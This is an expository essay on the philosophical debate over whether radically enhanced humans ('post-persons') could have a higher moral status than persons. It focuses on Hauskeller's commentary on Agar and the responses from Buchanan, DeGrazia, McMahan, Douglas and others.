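# Michael Hauskeller on the moral status of enhanced "post-persons"

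## Buchanan and Agar on whether any being could rank above persons

Moral status is how much a being counts morally compared with other beings. Most people put a human adult above a dog and a dog above a stone. Clarke and Savulescu (2021) observe in *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* that hardly anyone in Western liberal societies disputes that ordinary adults all rank equally, however much cleverer or kinder some are than others. Since about 2009, a small group of philosophers, many of them bioethicists, has argued over whether any being could rank above persons. They mostly have in mind radically enhanced humans, whose genetic engineering or brain implants give them capacities far beyond those of any human so far. If such beings had a higher moral status than persons, they would be "post-persons" (some authors say "supra-persons"), and it might then be right to sacrifice one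 of us for their sake in cases where it is now wrong to sacrifice one human for another.

Russell Powell writes in *The biomedical enhancement of moral status* that Allen Buchanan was the first to treat the subject systematically. Buchanan did so in a 2009 article and a 2011 book, and doubted that post-persons were possible. David DeGrazia disagreed with him in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in 2012. Buchanan, Nicholas Agar, James Wilson and Thomas Douglas wrote commentaries, and DeGrazia answered all four in *Genetic Enhancement, Post-persons, and Moral Status* (2012). Agar then published *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?* as a feature article in the journal's second issue of 2013. He argued that post-persons are possible but that it would be wrong to create them.

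Five commentaries accompanied the article. Michael Hauskeller's two-page commentary, *The moral status of post-persons* (2013), rejects both claims. Hauskeller holds that we lack sufficient grounds to expect radically enhanced humans to have a higher moral status than unenhanced ones, and that even if they did, creating them would not be morally wrong.

Among the other commentators, Ingmar Persson (2013), in *Is Agar biased against 'post-persons'?*, granted that a higher status is possible and disputed only Agar's claim that creating post-persons would be wrong. Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, took much the same position. Robert Sparrow (2012), in *The perils of post-persons*, sided with Agar and thought the danger was greater than Agar allowed. David Wasserman (2012), in *Devoured by our own children*, doubted both claims, as Hauskeller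 did. Agar replied to his critics in the same issue. The journal received Hauskeller's text on July 12, 2012 and put it online on September 27, months before the printed issue, so some citations give the year as 2012 and others as 2013.

### Standing, status and persons

Buchanan distinguishes moral standing from moral status, which people often confuse. A being has moral standing if it "counts morally, in its own right", and it either has standing or lacks it. Moral status is comparative, so two beings can both have standing while one counts for more. According to Agar, a rise in status strengthens a being's claim to certain kinds of good treatment and makes it less eligible for certain kinds of harm.

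"Person" is also a technical term here. In the Kantian usage that Buchanan prefers, and that Agar mostly adopts for the argument, a person is a being with the capacity for practical reasoning, which is roughly the ability to work out what to do in the light of reasons. Persons can hold others accountable and be held accountable themselves. They need not have human bodies. Agar gives the example of a sheep with cybernetic modifications that give it mental powers identical to those of human persons, and which should therefore qualify for the moral protections due to persons. The example also works with the definition that goes back to John Locke, on which a person is a rational, self-conscious being aware that its interests persist over time, though the modifications needed might differ slightly. Agar thinks his points hold for any account that makes some cognitive capacity essential to personhood.

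Almost nobody in the debate denies that turning the sheep into a person would raise its moral status. Powell puts the same case with a dog and finds that nearly all parties agree. They disagree about whether a further change could raise a person to a higher status still. Buchanan uses "mere person" for a person who meets no criterion for any status higher than personhood. A post-person would still be a person, but not a mere person.

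Status enhancement is different from making people morally better. Persson and Julian Savulescu have suggested improving people's conduct or character by boosting empathy and cooperativeness, while Douglas has proposed damping the emotions that get in the way of acting well. Agar calls these disposition enhancements. Status enhancement concerns what others owe a being, so the modified sheep would have a person's protections even if it turned out to be a liar. The two kinds of enhancement are connected in Kantian ethics, where the capacity to make moral judgments entitles persons to respect. But a being can have that capacity without using it admirably. Buchanan relied on this distinction in *Still unconvinced, but still tentative* (2012), his commentary on DeGrazia, who had imagined enhanced people who were far more rational and impartial than we are and almost never suffered from weakness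 of will. Buchanan replied that such beings would be morally more admirable than us but would not have a higher moral status.

### Buchanan's threshold

Buchanan starts from what he calls the moral equality assumption, that all who have the characteristics sufficient for being a person have the same moral status. Few people would want to give up this assumption, but it is a little puzzling because human persons differ a great deal in how well they reason about what to do. If that kind of reasoning gives persons their status, it is unclear why better reasoners do not have a higher status.

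Buchanan argues that personhood is a threshold. Any being with the capacity for practical reasoning and mutual accountability is a person, and being better at using that capacity doesn't raise its moral status. Wealth, by contrast, is scalar, since every extra coin makes its owner a bit richer. Ivars Neiders (2015), in *Can There Be Post-Persons and What Can We Learn From Considering Their Possibility?*, compares personhood to a driver's licence. A superb driver and a barely competent one have the same rights on the road because both passed the test.

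Improving a person's practical reasoning, however much, cannot take her across the line, because she has already crossed it. In a sentence that both Agar and McMahan quote, Buchanan writes that the result would presumably be "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being".

Buchanan's point about thresholds rests on a substantive idea, that our dealings with a being have to change in kind once it can respond to reasons. We must reason with it where we might have manipulated it, we need a special justification for coercing it, and we may hold it responsible for what it does. Buchanan finds it hard to see how more of the same capacity, however much more, could bring another change of comparable importance. This leaves defenders of post-persons with a dilemma. If they drop the threshold, then of any two accountable beings the one with the greater capacity has the higher status, which would already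 rank ordinary people above and below one another. If they keep the idea of a threshold, they ought to be able to say where the next one lies, and Buchanan thought that DeGrazia could not.

The threshold depends on a choice between two accounts of where moral status comes from. On an interest-based account, what we owe a being depends on its interests. In the version Buchanan has in mind, as Neiders describes it, the more interests a being has, the higher its status, along a continuum with no sharp divisions. This leaves room for beings with a higher status than ours. Sparrow suggests creatures that are telepathic, live for hundreds of centuries, or enjoy pleasures we cannot imagine. They would have interests we lack, which could be enough to rank them above us. On the respect-based account, which descends from Kant, all who have the capacity for practical reason and accountability have a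 worth that makes them in some sense inviolable, and we owe them equal respect.

Buchanan tentatively prefers the respect-based account. It fits the common conviction that persons have a distinct and higher status than rats, whereas the interest-based account seems to him closer to debunking the idea of different moral statuses. More importantly, the respect-based account explains why persons are equal. If respect is due to anyone with the capacity, then having more of the capacity cannot earn more respect. Moral equality therefore follows from the reason persons matter and doesn't have to be assumed.

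Buchanan is not convinced that there could be beings above a higher threshold until someone explains what that threshold would be like. He does not offer this as proof that post-persons are impossible, and he warns against confusing "a failure of imagination with conceptual incoherence".

### Agar's case for a higher status

Agar grants Buchanan the Kantian account, including its threshold, and tries to show that it allows for something above persons. He could have answered by switching to an interest-based account.

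He begins with Douglas's distinction between two kinds of threshold. Above a strong threshold, no further improvement in capacity makes any difference to moral status. Above a weak threshold, moderate improvements make no difference, but much larger ones could. Suppose that "moderate" covers the whole range of human ability above the minimum for personhood, from the person who only just qualifies to the best practical reasoner who ever lived. Then all living persons would have the same moral status under either kind of threshold, so we cannot tell from the equality we observe which kind there is.

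Agar points out that we use weak thresholds all the time. A language school tests its applicants and sorts them into introductory, intermediate and advanced Spanish. Some intermediate students only just avoided the introductory class and others just missed the advanced one, but the school treats them alike. A big enough difference in ability still puts a student in another class. Any scale with more than one threshold has to work like this, because nothing can lie above a strong threshold. Agar concludes at this stage only that if personhood is a weak threshold, the logic of thresholds does not rule out a higher status. Whether there is one remains open.

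If persons are inviolable, so that nobody may sacrifice one for the benefit of others, it is unclear what further protection a post-person could have. Agar takes his answer from Jeff McMahan's *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* (2009), which denies that persons are absolutely inviolable. McMahan thinks most people accept that killing one innocent person could be permissible if there were no other way to stop the killing of a very large number of others. Against those who do not accept this, he compares the mildest act that still counts as torture with an act that is only slightly less bad for the victim and just fails to count. Someone who forbids torture absolutely must rule out the first even to avert a vast catastrophe, while allowing the second to avert a smaller one. McMahan finds this arbitrary, and the same problem arises for any absolute prohibition, since there will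 always be cases just on either side of its boundary.

On his view, people really believe that everyone is violable to some degree. Judging by what we do to animals for a slightly nicer meal, we consider them highly violable, and human adults hardly violable at all. Agar's own example is a nuclear reactor about to destroy a town, where sacrificing a small number of the plant's workers to prevent the disaster would be acceptable. He calls such a case a supreme emergency, a rare situation in which sacrificing someone is the only way to prevent a far greater harm.

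Once inviolability comes in degrees, some beings could have more of it than we do. McMahan uses hypothetical numbers to illustrate how a being's higher status would change the number of lives that must be saved to justify a killing. Suppose we agree that killing one innocent person is permissible only if it is the only way to save about a thousand other innocent people from being wrongfully killed. Now suppose there are also supra-persons, whose psychological capacities exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals, and who also live longer and have a greater capacity for well-being. It might then be permissible to kill one ordinary person to save 950 supra-persons, or even 900. Killing one supra-person might be justified only if it saved more than a thousand ordinary people, perhaps 1,100 or even 2,000.

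McMahan suggests that there might be a second threshold rather than a smooth rise in protection with ability. All persons would be equal above the lower threshold and all supra-persons, presumably, equal above the upper one. He suspects that Buchanan is right about simply adding to the capacities we already have. But self-consciousness and the other capacities that set us apart from animals seem to have emerged when evolution improved several lesser ones together, and further enhancement might produce something new in the same way. Supra-persons might, for example, have free will in a strong sense, which many people have thought ranks us above animals but which many philosophers now think we lack. Or they might be able to experience other individuals' mental states directly while reflecting on them from their own point of view, which would serve moral agency better than empathy does. McMahan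 concedes that these speculations "prove nothing", but he remarks that the alternative, a single line with all of us just above it and nothing higher, is suspiciously flattering to us.

Agar regards the difficulty of describing a higher status as the most serious obstacle, and he deals with it differently. He argues that we should expect to be unable to describe such a status, and he does not attempt to.

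We can imagine an enhanced mind reading the twenty-volume *Oxford English Dictionary* in minutes, but we cannot imagine anyone proving that the square root of 2 is a rational number, because nobody could do it. Our failure to imagine how greater intelligence might confer a higher moral status could likewise be due to its impossibility. But if the criterion for that status is a *cognitive* capacity, we might fail because we lack the capacity ourselves. To understand a form of reasoning properly is to be able to carry it out, at least haltingly. Agar compares this to understanding Gödel's incompleteness theorem. A person who really understands the proof can reproduce its key steps with pencil and paper, and one who can only report that arithmetic is incomplete does not understand it in that sense. Similarly, if we properly understood the practical reasoning that makes a post-person, we could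 do some of it, and we would then be post-persons ourselves, though not very bright ones. Mere persons might notice that post-persons redirected suffering towards them and still have no real grasp of why this was justified.

That only makes our silence compatible with there being higher statuses, and Agar himself says it is equally compatible with there being none. To get further, he proposes that we consider what cleverer beings would think. In mathematics, people of moderate talent defer to those who are plainly better at it. It still seems absurd to Agar that 0.99 recurring is identical to 1, but he believes it because better mathematicians do. He thinks moral questions call for similar deference, provided that the cleverer beings are sincere. He draws on the philosopher Michael Smith, who holds that true moral claims are those people would accept if they were ideally rational and ideally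 well informed. No enhanced being would reach that ideal, but it would know every morally relevant fact that we know, and more, and would reason about them better. Its conclusions are therefore more likely than ours to be ones that ideally rational and informed people would accept.

The question is then whether beings sufficiently cleverer than us would recognise a status above personhood. Agar's answer depends on how far the relevant abilities can improve. Some abilities have a limit. A person could in principle know English perfectly, because there is nothing more to know than what its speakers collectively know. Mathematical ability has no such limit, and Agar thinks practical reasoning is like mathematics in this respect, since memory, logical inference and the power of abstraction can all go on improving. That leaves two hypotheses. Either superior beings would recognise some degree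 of improvement as bringing a higher status, or they would recognise none, however great the improvement.

Agar decides between them by induction from the moral statuses that many philosophers already acknowledge. A rock has a status of zero. (Agar counts this as having a status, unlike the concept of roundness, which cannot be sacrificed. In Buchanan's terms, the rock lacks moral standing.) Sentient animals that are not persons, such as sheep, cats and toads, count in their own right but for less than persons do. It would be a moral mistake to save a rock from a burning building rather than a cat, or a cat rather than a person. These three statuses fall within the range of mental powers that we know from direct experience. Since mental powers could improve without limit beyond that range, Agar thinks it unlikely that there is no fourth status there.

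Agar calls the argument moderately strong but admits that it rests on little evidence. He compares it to the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, where scientists reason from the one planet known to have intelligent life to the likelihood of others among billions. He thinks his own inference is better because it extrapolates from three cases rather than one.

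## Why Hauskeller doubts that enhanced people would have a higher moral status

Hauskeller agrees with Agar that a rock has a moral status of zero, but he thinks this only summarizes facts about rocks. Rocks cannot feel or think, so nobody can hurt or kill one, and nothing we do to a rock makes any difference to it. Once we know that, being told that rocks have zero moral status adds nothing to our understanding of how to treat them. In general, Hauskeller writes, we ascribe moral status "mostly as a convenient shorthand" for a difference in capacities that strikes us as morally relevant.

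The freely available text of the commentary ends where Hauskeller turns to animals, so the rest of his argument is reconstructed from that premise. A sheep can feel, so we can hurt it, and that is a reason not to kick it. A person can also make plans and weigh reasons, so we can wrong her in ways we cannot wrong a sheep, for instance by overruling her decisions about her own life. In both cases, we should or shouldn't do something because of a capacity the individual has. "Higher status" is shorthand for our having more of these obligations, or weightier ones.

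If that is all it means, then before asking whether radically enhanced people would have a higher status, we have to say what they could do or undergo that we cannot, and what treatment this would justify. Agar's enhanced mind can read the *Oxford English Dictionary* in minutes, but it is hard to see what we would owe such a reader that we don't owe a slow one, let alone why anyone might sacrifice the slow one to save it. Perhaps we could torture a telepath by flooding its mind with other people's pain, and then we would have a duty towards it that we don't have towards each other. But we also owe special care to people with peanut allergies, and nobody thinks this gives them a higher moral status. A capacity would give its owner a higher status in Agar's sense only if it made the owner's life or well-being count for more than ours when the two conflict.

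Hauskeller says that we lack sufficient grounds to expect enhanced people to have a higher moral status, which is weaker than saying they could not have one. Buchanan reaches a similar doubt from the premise that, above some threshold, more of the same capacity makes no difference to moral status. Hauskeller's premise doesn't require a threshold. More capacity might well make a difference, but it is up to those who think so to show how.

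Buchanan can use the threshold to explain why persons are equal, but the shorthand view alone cannot explain this, since people's capacities vary a great deal. Hauskeller would have to say that these variations are not morally relevant, and it isn't enough that they seem irrelevant to us. Such a difference seemed relevant to Aristotle, who, as Clarke and Savulescu recall in *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status*, defended slavery on the ground that some people lacked the capacity for significant deliberation and foresight.

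Clarke and Savulescu also mention a rival account, on which the purpose of talking about moral status is to explain how a being's non-moral capacities are connected to what others owe it. If status explains something, we might have evidence for a status before we can describe it, as astronomers inferred Neptune from its pull on Uranus before anyone had identified it through a telescope. Agar needs an account like this, but on Hauskeller's view there is nothing to discover beyond the capacities and the treatment they call for.

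### DeGrazia and Buchanan on levels of status

DeGrazia has also called moral status a convenient shorthand. In *Moral Status*, DeGrazia and Millum (2021) explain what it stands for. To say that dogs have moral status is to say that they have interests, that moral agents have obligations about how to treat them, and that these obligations are based on the dogs' interests. The term saves time, and it conveys that a being matters for more than its usefulness to others.

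In his 2012 article DeGrazia used the enhanced people he had imagined to challenge Buchanan. They live in the year 2145, typically learn ten or twelve languages, and disagree among themselves about whether they may sacrifice unenhanced people for the greater good. DeGrazia isn't sure who is right, but he holds that these beings would have about as much justification for ranking themselves above persons as persons have for ranking themselves above animals, so anyone who accepts the second ranking should also accept the first. He tentatively prefers to do away with levels of moral status altogether.

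This would not mean treating everyone alike. DeGrazia discusses a well-known case in which four people and a dog are in a sinking lifeboat, and all will drown unless one goes overboard. He agrees that it should be the dog, but the reason could be that the dog has less to lose by dying. He also points out that he can drag his dog to the vet, or stop his young daughter from drinking alcohol, without the justification he would need for overruling a competent adult. That needn't mean his daughter has a lower moral status than an adult.

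Hauskeller could welcome all this, but it also shows how little may change when we drop the word "status". Suppose that a post-person, with centuries of unimaginably rich life ahead, would lose far more by dying than any of us would. DeGrazia's explanation of the lifeboat case would then seem to favour throwing one of us overboard to save the post-person. Rights might forbid this. DeGrazia and Millum hold that persons have rights that block such trade-offs, because persons understand their own lives as a kind of story. But they also hold that animals with some lesser awareness of themselves over time have rights that are easier to override. This raises the question of whether beings with a much fuller awareness of themselves would have rights that are harder to override than ours. The shorthand view leaves that question open, though it makes clear what we would need to find out.

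Buchanan attacked DeGrazia's comparison between the step from dogs to us and the step from us to post-persons. DeGrazia had argued that accountability comes in degrees, and that a well-trained dog is slightly accountable because we can expect it to come when called and not to bite friends of the family. If dogs rank below us because they are so much less accountable, we could rank below post-persons for the same reason. Buchanan replied that even the most intelligent dogs are not accountable for reasons at all, whereas DeGrazia's post-persons only have more of something that we already have.

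In *Genetic Enhancement, Post-persons, and Moral Status*, DeGrazia allowed that Buchanan had made a decent case about dogs, though he doubted that very young persons were much more accountable than dogs. He mainly objected that Buchanan had made accountability the only property that matters. DeGrazia thought awareness of oneself over time, agency and symbolic thought were equally plausible candidates, and the evidence suggests that they come in different forms and degrees. The objection seems fair against Buchanan, who needs a single property with a clear threshold, but it doesn't apply to Hauskeller, who can let any capacity count so long as someone shows why it should.

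### Agar's mice

In his reply to the commentators, Agar uses mice to illustrate why we should expect to be unable to describe a status above our own. Mice that understood practical reasons well enough to see why persons rank above them would be persons themselves. If a sceptical mouse asked the others which capacity puts humans above mice, none of them could name it. Yet nearly everyone in this debate believes that humans do rank above mice.

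This is a good reply to anyone who infers that no higher status exists because we cannot describe one. But Hauskeller claims only that we have no grounds for expecting a higher status, and the mice have none either. A mouse that believed in superior beings without further evidence would have been right by luck. Agar therefore needs indirect evidence, which he looks for in his induction and in what cleverer beings would think.

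Mihailov and Dragomir (2018) argue in *Will cognitive enhancement create post-persons?* that Agar's induction fails. They first remove the rock from his examples. A rock has no interests, so we can speak of saving or sacrificing it only figuratively, and it is confusing to say that something with zero moral status has a moral status. Their view here is close to Hauskeller's. Without the rock, Agar has only two observed statuses, that of sentient animals and that of persons.

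Two cases might be enough if they were of the right sort. Agar compares his induction to the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, but that is a search for more of something we already know, whereas he reasons from two kinds of status to a third that nobody has observed. Mihailov and Dragomir accept that this could work if the known kinds formed a series. If *Homo erectus* had had one moral status and *Homo sapiens* a higher one because of its greater cognitive powers, we could more confidently expect another large improvement to bring a still higher status. But on Agar's account, animals have their status because they can feel, and persons have theirs because they have practical reason. Since the second status came with a different capacity, it is little evidence of what would happen if practical reason kept improving. At most it suggests that some wholly new capacity might bring a new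 status, which is closer to McMahan's speculation than to Agar's.

They also point out that generalizing from a small sample requires a supporting theory. We can reason from one inhabited planet to others because we know a fair amount about the conditions that made life possible here, and nothing suggests that those conditions are unique to Earth. We need less theory to predict that a lobster will turn red when boiled, because so many already have. With post-persons we have neither a theory nor a large number of cases.

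Another of their points seems weaker. They observe that moral progress has so far extended equality to more people, through civil rights, women's rights and disability rights, and they suggest that better reasoning might continue the trend and raise everyone's status. Perhaps it would, but the people who won those rights already had the capacities that mattered, and others had failed to recognise this. We can't infer much from their history about beings with capacities that nobody has had before.

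Agar's appeal to cleverer beings also has problems. Wasserman considers the analogy with mathematics extreme even for someone who believes in objective moral truths. Michael Smith, on whom Agar relies, had pointed only to the gradual consensus on matters such as slavery, workers' and women's rights, and democracy, which is very different from a proof that experts can check. Wasserman also questions whether cognitively enhanced beings would be likely to conclude in good faith that they had a higher status than us. That conclusion would be very convenient for them, whereas a mathematician who tells us that 0.99 recurring equals 1 has nothing to gain from our believing it. Agar does require the enhanced beings to be sincere, but sincere people can still be biased.

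It is also unclear whether cleverer beings would agree with each other. DeGrazia imagines post-persons who reason far better than we do but are split into several camps over this question. His example is fictional, but Agar needs some reason to think that real post-persons would agree. Even if they did, that would settle the question only if there were a fact for them to discover. Mihailov and Dragomir note that if moral statuses result from conventions, we can decide whether to grant anyone a higher one. Hauskeller's remark about what "strikes us" as relevant would fit that view, though it doesn't commit him to it.

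### Whether anything stops at personhood

It can still seem odd that capacities should matter so much up to our own level and then stop mattering. Clarke and Savulescu argue that if we rank above animals because of our superior cognitive capacities, we should be open to the idea that beings with capacities superior to ours would rank above us. Hauskeller could be open to this idea and still say that we don't have sufficient grounds to expect it. His position becomes harder to defend if someone can describe a capacity that would give a being a higher moral status than ours.

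Agar's later book, *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), discusses DeGrazia's post-persons, McMahan's freer and more conscious beings, and Douglas's proposal about people who could take part in a new form of social cooperation. Sparrow thinks post-persons are easier to conceive of than Agar suggests. Utilitarian philosophers already distinguish persons from many animals by the desire to go on existing, which those animals typically lack. Sparrow imagines telepaths, whose extra interests could set them apart from ordinary persons in the same way.

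Sparrow thinks it could happen on a Kantian view as well. What we count as practical reasoning depends on our way of life and what we take to be normal ability. Children can give and follow reasons to some extent, but we still don't regard them as full persons. Creatures that lived for 100,000 years might similarly regard us as gadflies, unable to sustain a thought long enough to reason properly. Others that communicated by direct neural interface might struggle to understand us as making coherent moral claims. If such beings held one another accountable in ways we couldn't take part in, they might raise the standard for personhood until we no longer met it.

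These capacities are definite, but it is less clear what treatment they would justify. We overrule children for their own good, but we don't think we may sacrifice them for the benefit of adults. If we were to post-persons as children are to us, they might be entitled to run our lives, which is bad enough but is not the sacrifice Agar fears. The gadfly comparison would justify much more. But Buchanan could reply that we would still give and respond to reasons, however slowly, and that we would not lose this capacity just because someone else had set a higher standard.

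That reply relies on a threshold for moral status, and Floris and Timmer (2025) argue in *Arbitrariness and the Threshold for Moral Status* that such a threshold is hard to justify. They imagine a scale for whatever capacity gives persons their status, with a dolphin at 4, a three-year-old child at 6 and an adult at 10. If the line for personhood is at 5, the child is above it and the dolphin below. But nobody can give a principled reason for drawing it at 5 rather than at 4 or 6. Buchanan answered this sort of worry by saying that the lower boundary may be fuzzy. Floris and Timmer reply that the edges of a fuzzy zone are just as arbitrary. Vagueness is harmless when we tell children to play outside until it gets dark, but it is a poor basis for deciding how much a being counts.

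They conclude that crossing the line can raise a being's status only moderately, and that any large difference in status must come mainly from how far apart two beings are on the scale. The child then ranks only a little above the dolphin. Adults too rank only a little above dolphins, unless we put them above young children. Persons could still rank far above rats, which are a long way below the line.

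A post-person might score 50 on the same scale. If status stays level above the line, the post-person is our equal, and dolphins are not far below any of us. If status keeps rising above the line, we can still rank well above dolphins, but the post-person may rank far above us. Floris and Timmer also discuss Shelly Kagan's suggestion that any degree of autonomy gives a being some claim to rights, and that more autonomy makes those rights stronger. A more autonomous post-person would then have stronger rights than ours, but some people would also have stronger rights than others. The post-person's advantage could be small if further increases in autonomy strengthened rights less and less.

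Hauskeller cannot avoid the problem of arbitrary lines just by treating moral status as shorthand. Floris and Timmer point out that someone who gives up the concept still has to say how much of a capacity a being needs before we have obligations towards it. This objection is less serious for Hauskeller than for Buchanan, because Hauskeller's doubt about post-persons doesn't depend on a sharp line at personhood. But it does mean that he can't reassure us merely by pointing out that nobody has found the next threshold. A large enough difference in a capacity that matters might be sufficient for a higher status even without a threshold, and he would have to explain why radical enhancement would not produce such a difference.

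## Why Hauskeller denies that creating post-persons would be wrong

If radical enhancement could produce people with a higher moral status than ours, Agar thinks it would be wrong to create them, because they would be "especially morally needy beings". Once they existed, their needs would take precedence over ours, and meeting those needs could require us to sacrifice a great deal. But nobody has an obligation to create them, and beings that never exist have no needs.

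Agar compares the risk to climate change, without claiming to be certain that things would turn out badly. Greenhouse gases may have disastrous effects, and that is reason enough to emit less of them, even though the industries responsible provide jobs and profits. Similarly, he thinks the harm from post-persons would be so bad that we would be wrong not to try to prevent it, even if its probability were only moderate. He would therefore rule out any degree of cognitive enhancement that risks raising someone's moral status.

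Agar assumes an orderly transition to "mixed societies", in which post-persons live alongside mere persons and treat them exactly as they deserve. So he does not have in mind the harm familiar from science fiction, or Francis Fukuyama's worry that posthumans might enslave humans. In his view, if a post-person sacrificed one of us, the sacrifice would be justified, and the victim could complain only about whoever had decided to create post-persons. Agar again compares this to climate change. If officials shared out dwindling food and land by perfectly fair rules, those who went without should blame the people whose earlier choices had caused the shortage.

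### Supreme emergencies and supreme opportunities

In a supreme emergency, such as the failing reactor, mere persons would be the first candidates for sacrifice. This doesn't worry Agar very much, because such emergencies are rare and mere persons might feel that the scientific and economic gains from enhancement made up for the extra risk.

He worries more about what he calls supreme opportunities, cases where sacrificing a being that counts morally would bring a great benefit. These come up far more often. We eat animals because they are tasty and nutritious, and we perform painful and lethal experiments on them for clues about human diseases. We insist on limiting the suffering but still allow it.

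Strict rules limit what researchers may do to human subjects, even when a dangerous experiment might bring enormous medical benefits. So an emergency can sometimes justify sacrificing persons, but an opportunity for great benefits apparently cannot. Agar considers two explanations for this protection. Persons might have it because they are capable of practical reason, which they would still be if post-persons existed. Or they might have it because nobody involved has a higher status, in which case they would lose it as soon as somebody did.

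Agar prefers the explanation from rank and supports it by induction. We may feed carrots to rabbits, and we may experiment on rhesus monkeys to find treatments for people. In both cases, the difference in status seems to permit sacrificing the lower for the higher. Agar thinks Kant could still be right about the incomparable value of persons in every situation that doesn't involve post-persons.

But the examples fit the other explanation equally well, because carrots and monkeys lack practical reason and so would lack any protection it provides. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need a case in which one being with practical reason ranks below another, and we don't have one. Someone could therefore accept that post-persons would rank above us and still deny that they could sacrifice us for benefits, since their higher status might matter only in emergencies.

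Douglas suggested to Agar that this might be so if the difference in status were real but small. Agar replied that the gaps in status we know of make a big difference to how we may treat a being, and that we should expect the same of a gap between two weak thresholds. In the Spanish school, for instance, neighbouring classes get quite different lessons. But the brightest mere person and the dullest post-person could be nearly alike, and it is hard to believe that the mere person might still be eligible for lethal experiments that benefit the post-person. A school has practical reasons for sorting its students into a few classes, but it is unclear what would justify sorting people this way when their lives are at stake. Floris and Timmer's objection to sharp lines therefore counts against Agar, at least for post-persons who are just over the line.

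If Agar is right, our kinship with post-persons would make things worse for us. Researchers use monkeys because they are similar enough to humans to serve as models of human disease, and mere persons might be ideal models for the diseases of post-persons. Post-persons would probably also find uses for us that we cannot foresee, just as humans use many things that apes have no use for. Agar mentions the futurist Ray Kurzweil's prediction that enhanced minds will spread through the universe and turn all matter and energy into a substrate for thought, possibly including the matter in our brains and bodies.

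Agar doesn't expect us to get enough in return. Experiments on rhesus monkeys may help to produce a treatment for Parkinson's disease, but if the treatment were expensive, we would consider giving it to a monkey only after all human patients had received it. Nor would we use new construction techniques to build stimulating environments for sheep while people still needed better housing. He concludes that a being with low status has some protection against harm but little claim to a share of the benefits. Post-persons would probably meet our needs only after all of their own, so our best hope would be for technology to create enough for everyone.

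### What Hauskeller claims

Hauskeller notes that on Agar's view there would be many supreme opportunities, not just the occasional emergency. He still holds that even if enhanced humans had a higher status, it would not "be morally wrong to bring about their existence". The freely available opening of his commentary includes this conclusion but not the argument for it. His doubts about higher status can't be the reason, since the conclusion assumes for the sake of argument that enhanced humans would have it.

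Hauskeller's claim is also fairly limited. According to Michael Cook's short news report on the debate, Catholic Exchange's *Dangerous*, Hauskeller thinks that creating post-persons would not be wrong "on those grounds", meaning because of their higher status. He could still object to creating them for some other reason, for instance if the technology were unsafe.

Hauskeller can deny that creating post-persons would be wrong without welcoming them. Rakić (2015), in *We Must Create Beings with Moral Standing Superior to Our Own*, sorts Agar's commentators by whether they consider post-persons possible and desirable. He lists Persson and Douglas as thinking them desirable, and Hauskeller (and arguably Wasserman) as thinking them unlikely but "not undesirable". Even "not undesirable" may go further than Hauskeller's sentence does, because someone can regret an outcome without thinking it was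 wrong to bring it about.

### Compensation

Douglas calls the harm that Agar fears a "meta-harm", because it consists in becoming more liable to permissible harm. It needn't involve anyone's death. Douglas (2015), in *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, points out that we have the right to set up democratic institutions too complicated for children to take part in. Beings capable of much more sophisticated cooperation might have the right to replace our institutions with ones too complicated for us.

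Agar argues that mere persons would be worse off overall, because they would get too little in exchange for this greater liability. Douglas replies that Agar has forgotten his own assumption that post-persons would never mistreat us. Rhesus monkeys are probably worse off because humans exist, but humans frequently mistreat them. The right comparison is with a world in which people treat animals only in morally justified ways. It isn't clear that animals in that world would be worse off than if there were no people. That depends on how much compensation people would owe the animals they harmed, which Agar doesn't discuss.

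Agar could answer that his examples aren't cases of mistreatment, since he thinks we are right to treat human patients before monkeys. If we are, lower status limits what a being can claim even from those who treat it justly. But this priority only determines who comes first when a treatment is scarce. We might still owe quite a lot to a monkey that suffered so that we could develop the treatment. Mere persons, unlike monkeys, could also ask for compensation and give reasons for it. Those who die in an experiment would have to be compensated beforehand, perhaps with wealth and medical care good enough to make up for the risk of being chosen.

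Persson and Savulescu have argued that people need moral enhancement to avoid destroying one another. According to Catholic Exchange, Persson writes that, if this is correct, mere persons will benefit in the longer run from having "morally wiser post-persons who can help them avoid catastrophe". That benefit would be enormous and might easily outweigh a small risk of being sacrificed. But it would come from the post-persons' wisdom, not their moral status. If we could make some people wiser without raising their moral status, we would get the same help without becoming easier to sacrifice.

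### Whether the good could outweigh the harm

Douglas's more important objection is that creating post-persons could be permissible even if mere persons ended up worse off. He asks us to imagine a world with all the sentient animals that now exist but no people. A God-like observer must decide whether to create people, who will often have rich and fulfilling lives. The observer knows that creating them will make the animals' lives worse, partly by making the animals more liable to sacrifice, and that the animals will get no compensation. Douglas still finds it not at all clear that creating people would be wrong. He thinks the same could be true of creating post-persons, whose lives might be far more fulfilling than ours.

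We can have a good reason to do something we aren't obliged to do, so Agar needs more than the reply that we have no obligation to create post-persons. He also has to claim that benefits to post-persons don't make up for the costs to everyone else. The disagreement is therefore about whether the value of lives that would otherwise never exist can justify harming individuals who do exist. If it can't, the observer should have left the world to the animals. Most of us will find that difficult to accept, though we are hardly impartial, since we wouldn't be here if the observer had done so.

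We don't usually think that a being's status gives us a reason to create it. People rank above mice, but this doesn't by itself mean that we should produce more people. So post-persons' higher status doesn't seem to strengthen Douglas's case for creating them, even if their lives would count for more than ours. Douglas doesn't need to appeal to status, because he can rely on how good the lives of post-persons would be.

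His case is easier to make if the post-persons are existing people who have been enhanced. If they remain the same individuals, they benefit from becoming less liable to sacrifice, so some existing people gain while others lose. In earlier work, Douglas argued that status enhancement could leave unenhanced people less immune to permissible harm without worsening the overall distribution of immunity. For example, if half of humanity became post-persons, that half would gain some immunity while the other half lost some. Whether this would be worse overall depends on how large the gains and losses are and how much we object to the inequality.

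If everyone became a post-person at the same time, there would be no mere persons left to sacrifice. Rakić suggests that if we are the ones who eventually become post-persons, worrying about the survival of mere persons may amount to "a sort of species narcissism". Agar's argument concerns mixed societies, so it seems to fail if everyone is enhanced at once. But some people would probably refuse enhancement or be unable to get it, and the argument would still apply to them.

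### Bias and costly needs

Douglas complains that Agar considers only the point of view of those who remain mere persons. The title of Persson's commentary, *Is Agar biased against 'post-persons'?*, suggests a similar criticism. The suspicion is reasonable, because if post-persons rank above us and sacrifice us only when this is justified, an impartial judge would approve of every sacrifice Agar fears. Agar needs to explain why justified sacrifices should count so heavily against creating the beings who benefit from them.

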